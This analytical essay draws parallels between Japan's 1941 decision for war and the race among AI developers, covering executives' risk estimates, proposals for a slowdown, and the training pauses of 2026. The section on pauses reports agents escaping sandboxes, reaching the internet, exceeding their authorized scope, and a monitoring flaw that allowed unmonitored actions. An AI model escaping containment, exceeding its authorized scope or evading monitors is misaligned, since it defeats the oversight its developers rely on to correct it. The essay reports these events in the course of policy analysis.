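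The planners warned that Japan could not continue a war if it lost too much of its shipping. They still wrote that "we will manage by one means or another", and they calculated Japan's resources without comparing them to the enemy's. In the summer of 1941, the government's Total War Research Institute found that Japan had no chance of winning, according to Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War*, a post on a personal blog. But the institute's job was to supply studies, not to advise the government, as *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* explains.

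Senior naval officers had doubts too. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. He was about right, since Japan lost the Battle of Midway six months after Pearl Harbor. According to Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941*, Yamamoto was transferred from the navy ministry to the fleet to protect him from assassins angry at his advice against war. The threat of assassination gave other officers a reason to keep similar doubts to themselves.

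Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, admitted to the Emperor that Japan could not defeat the United States militarily. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) recounts that Nagano compared going to war to an operation with a 30% chance of saving a dying patient, and said the chance would be zero by the end of 1942.

Nagano's figures show why fighting in 1941 looked better than fighting later, but not why Japan had to fight at all. If victory did Japan no harm, a 30% chance of winning would justify war only if giving in did more than 70% as much harm as defeat. By calling the patient "dying", Nagano assumed that giving in was about as bad as losing. Some of his colleagues saw more room for compromise. On 12 October the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, told other ministers that an agreement with the Americans was still possible, according to records published by the Japanese archive JACAR.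 The army minister, Hideki Tojo, opposed the withdrawal from China that an agreement would have required, and became prime minister six days later.

### Wishful thinking or a calculated gamble

Historians disagree about how irrational Japan's decision to go to war was. Eri Hotta considers the war preventable and unwinnable, and blames a system in which officials did not say publicly what many of them thought privately. HistoryNet argues that it is hard to see how Japan could have achieved its imperial aims without war, unless the Western powers gave up their own empires in Southeast Asia. These views are compatible if war was Japan's only way to get an empire in the region but was still a terrible choice compared with doing without one.

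How the government made decisions also matters. Moriyama's *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* describes policy documents that used vague wording to postpone decisions and avoid dissent. The writer Karel van Wolferen, as summarized by Citizendium, blames rivalry between the services. The army assumed the navy would deal with the United States, and the navy wanted to protect its power and credibility. A government can therefore act more confidently than most of its members feel, because each vouches for one part of the plan and leaves the rest to others.

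The odds were also partly wishful thinking. Nagano was counting in part on Germany defeating the Soviet Union by the end of 1941 and invading Britain the next summer. Neither happened, and the Soviet army began its counterattack outside Moscow two days before Pearl Harbor.

Nagano could be pessimistic about Japan's chances and still be overconfident. If Japan's real chance was 5%, his estimate of 30% was 25 points too high, the same size of error as saying 95% when the truth is 70%. Japan's planners knew the attack was a gamble, but they overestimated their odds.

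### The odds that AI leaders have given

Some heads of AI companies have published estimates that sound almost as pessimistic as Nagano's. In October 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25%. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) notes that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the chance of things going wrong at 10 to 20%. He was already using that range in March 2024. The same piece reports that on 9 September 2026 the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who does not run a company, whether a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was unreasonable. Hinton said it was not unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the chance reliably.

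These figures concern AI in general, not P(control | first), the chance that the speaker's own company would keep control of its system. An executive could think that most of the danger comes from others.

Amodei has since sounded more hopeful. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This can be consistent with his 25%. If the risk is 2% with the right choices and 50% without them, and both cases are equally likely, the overall risk is 26%. But a listener who hears only "very small" will miss that it depends on making the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that things will turn out well if everyone does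 their job.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

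Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, and Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted to keep the American lead. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes his support for export controls and stronger protection against model theft.

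Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

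President Trump rejected the idea. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. He has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".

Critics also questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leader does have more to gain than its rivals from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. This is a reason to check Amodei's evidence, but not to assume that his worry is false.

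### Accepting the risk rather than falling behind

A short calculation shows when officials would be right to accept the double-digit risk of losing control that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. If racing is sure to stop the rival from winning, the largest risk an official should accept is

chance that the rival wins if we hold back × (harm if the rival wins ÷ harm from losing control)

If an official thinks China would have a 60% chance of winning if the United States did not race, and considers a Chinese win half as bad as losing control of AI, the official should accept a risk of losing control by racing of up to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If China's chance is only 20%, the limit falls to 10%. It falls further if the United States might race and still lose.

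So an official can reason correctly from these numbers and still take far too much risk, because the numbers about the rival are wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Anyone who believes this will judge losing to China to be about as harmful as losing control.

The argument also resembles Nagano's in neglecting negotiation. He compared fighting now with fighting later and said little about a settlement, and an official who compares racing with losing may likewise overlook an agreement with the rival. The United States and China have so far agreed on little more than talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A binding agreement is therefore a distant prospect, but it is not obviously harder to get than winning the race safely.

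### Whether developers are overconfident or trapped

An overconfident developer expects to keep control and would go ahead even without rivals. A trapped developer considers the risk too high but thinks a rival will go ahead anyway. One can tell them apart by asking what each would do if everyone else agreed to stop.

Amodei's requests for binding rules fit the second description. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Quartz reports that in an earlier essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Altman's quick agreement suggests that he would welcome a slower race if others slowed down too.

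However, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and only "infeasible" describes a trap. He thinks a pause is undesirable because AI has great benefits, because authoritarian states must not build it first, and because he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. The sources of overconfidence could affect this belief about control even if everything he says about his rivals is right.

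Zuckerberg's reply fits the overconfidence reading better, since he thinks existing incentives are enough. Those incentives have not prevented several serious incidents, but he could answer that companies corrected those failures without an industry-wide slowdown.

A developer can also be both trapped and overconfident. It might estimate the risk at 15% and reluctantly go ahead because of a rival, when the true risk is 30%. Feeling trapped can encourage motivated belief, because people who think they have no choice have little reason to look for evidence against what they are doing.

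### "Safer in our hands than in theirs"

Many AI companies were founded by people who believed someone else could not be trusted. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations (2025) that OpenAI's leaders had not taken the risks seriously enough. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI.

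This looks like the bias in the wargame, since the companies can't each be safer than all the others. One may still be right, and a company can support its claim with evidence such as published tests or access for outside evaluators. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, so the two companies may differ less than either would like.

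Being safer than a rival is also not enough to justify joining the race. Suppose a rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and yours has a 10% chance. If yours replaces the rival's, the risk falls to 10%. If both companies build their systems and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. To leave the world no worse off, you would have to persuade the rival to cut its risk to about 11%.

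Amodei's case depends on that kind of influence. He says Anthropic aims to lead a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its precautions, rather than to win a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws others into both races at once, and that its idea of the top is still far from safe enough. Neither has measured how much risk Anthropic's example removes or how much its speed adds.

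### The pauses of 2026

Stopping in the middle of a war can be disastrous. Napoleon waited five weeks in Moscow in 1812 for a peace offer that never came, and lost most of his army on the retreat. The Japanese fleet that sailed for Hawaii in November 1941 had orders to turn back if the negotiations succeeded, but once it attacked, Japan could not end the war simply by halting.

A developer that stops training a model keeps its chips, its staff and its earlier models. OpenAI and Anthropic both used this freedom in 2026.

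| Company and month | What it stopped | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Agents had escaped a sandbox in July | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Open-ended |
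| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next frontier model | To improve security and alignment, not because of an incident | At least six weeks, until January |

Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. It says it restarted that run on 28 August, although The Indian Express still described it as on hold in mid-September. Reuters covered the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic described a smaller pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), saying it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training.

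During an 11-day pause in frontier training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors. Separately, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs. The pause corrected some of OpenAI's overconfidence in its sandboxes, but OpenAI itself decided when it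 had learned enough to resume.

Anthropic's delay is harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. The post accepts that the delay is probably real because Anthropic disclosed it in an October filing for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and that smaller experiments continued. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

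Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which he thinks American companies lead Chinese ones. The actual delay would be shorter, since the smaller experiments make up some of the lost time.

Rivals did not match the delay. OpenAI had been training again since 1 October. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's November essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The site is hostile to Amodei's proposals, but its account of the releases is easy to check.

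A pause in AI training is easy to begin but hard for others to trust, because the developer can resume within a day, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. An army's withdrawal from a province is more convincing because the army would have to fight to get it back. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data center that is training the next model looks much like one that is answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in the companies could help if rivals believe them.

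A pause also has to come while the system is still under the developer's control, because a developer can't recall a model that others have already copied. Anthropic is using part of its delay to make its model weights harder to steal.
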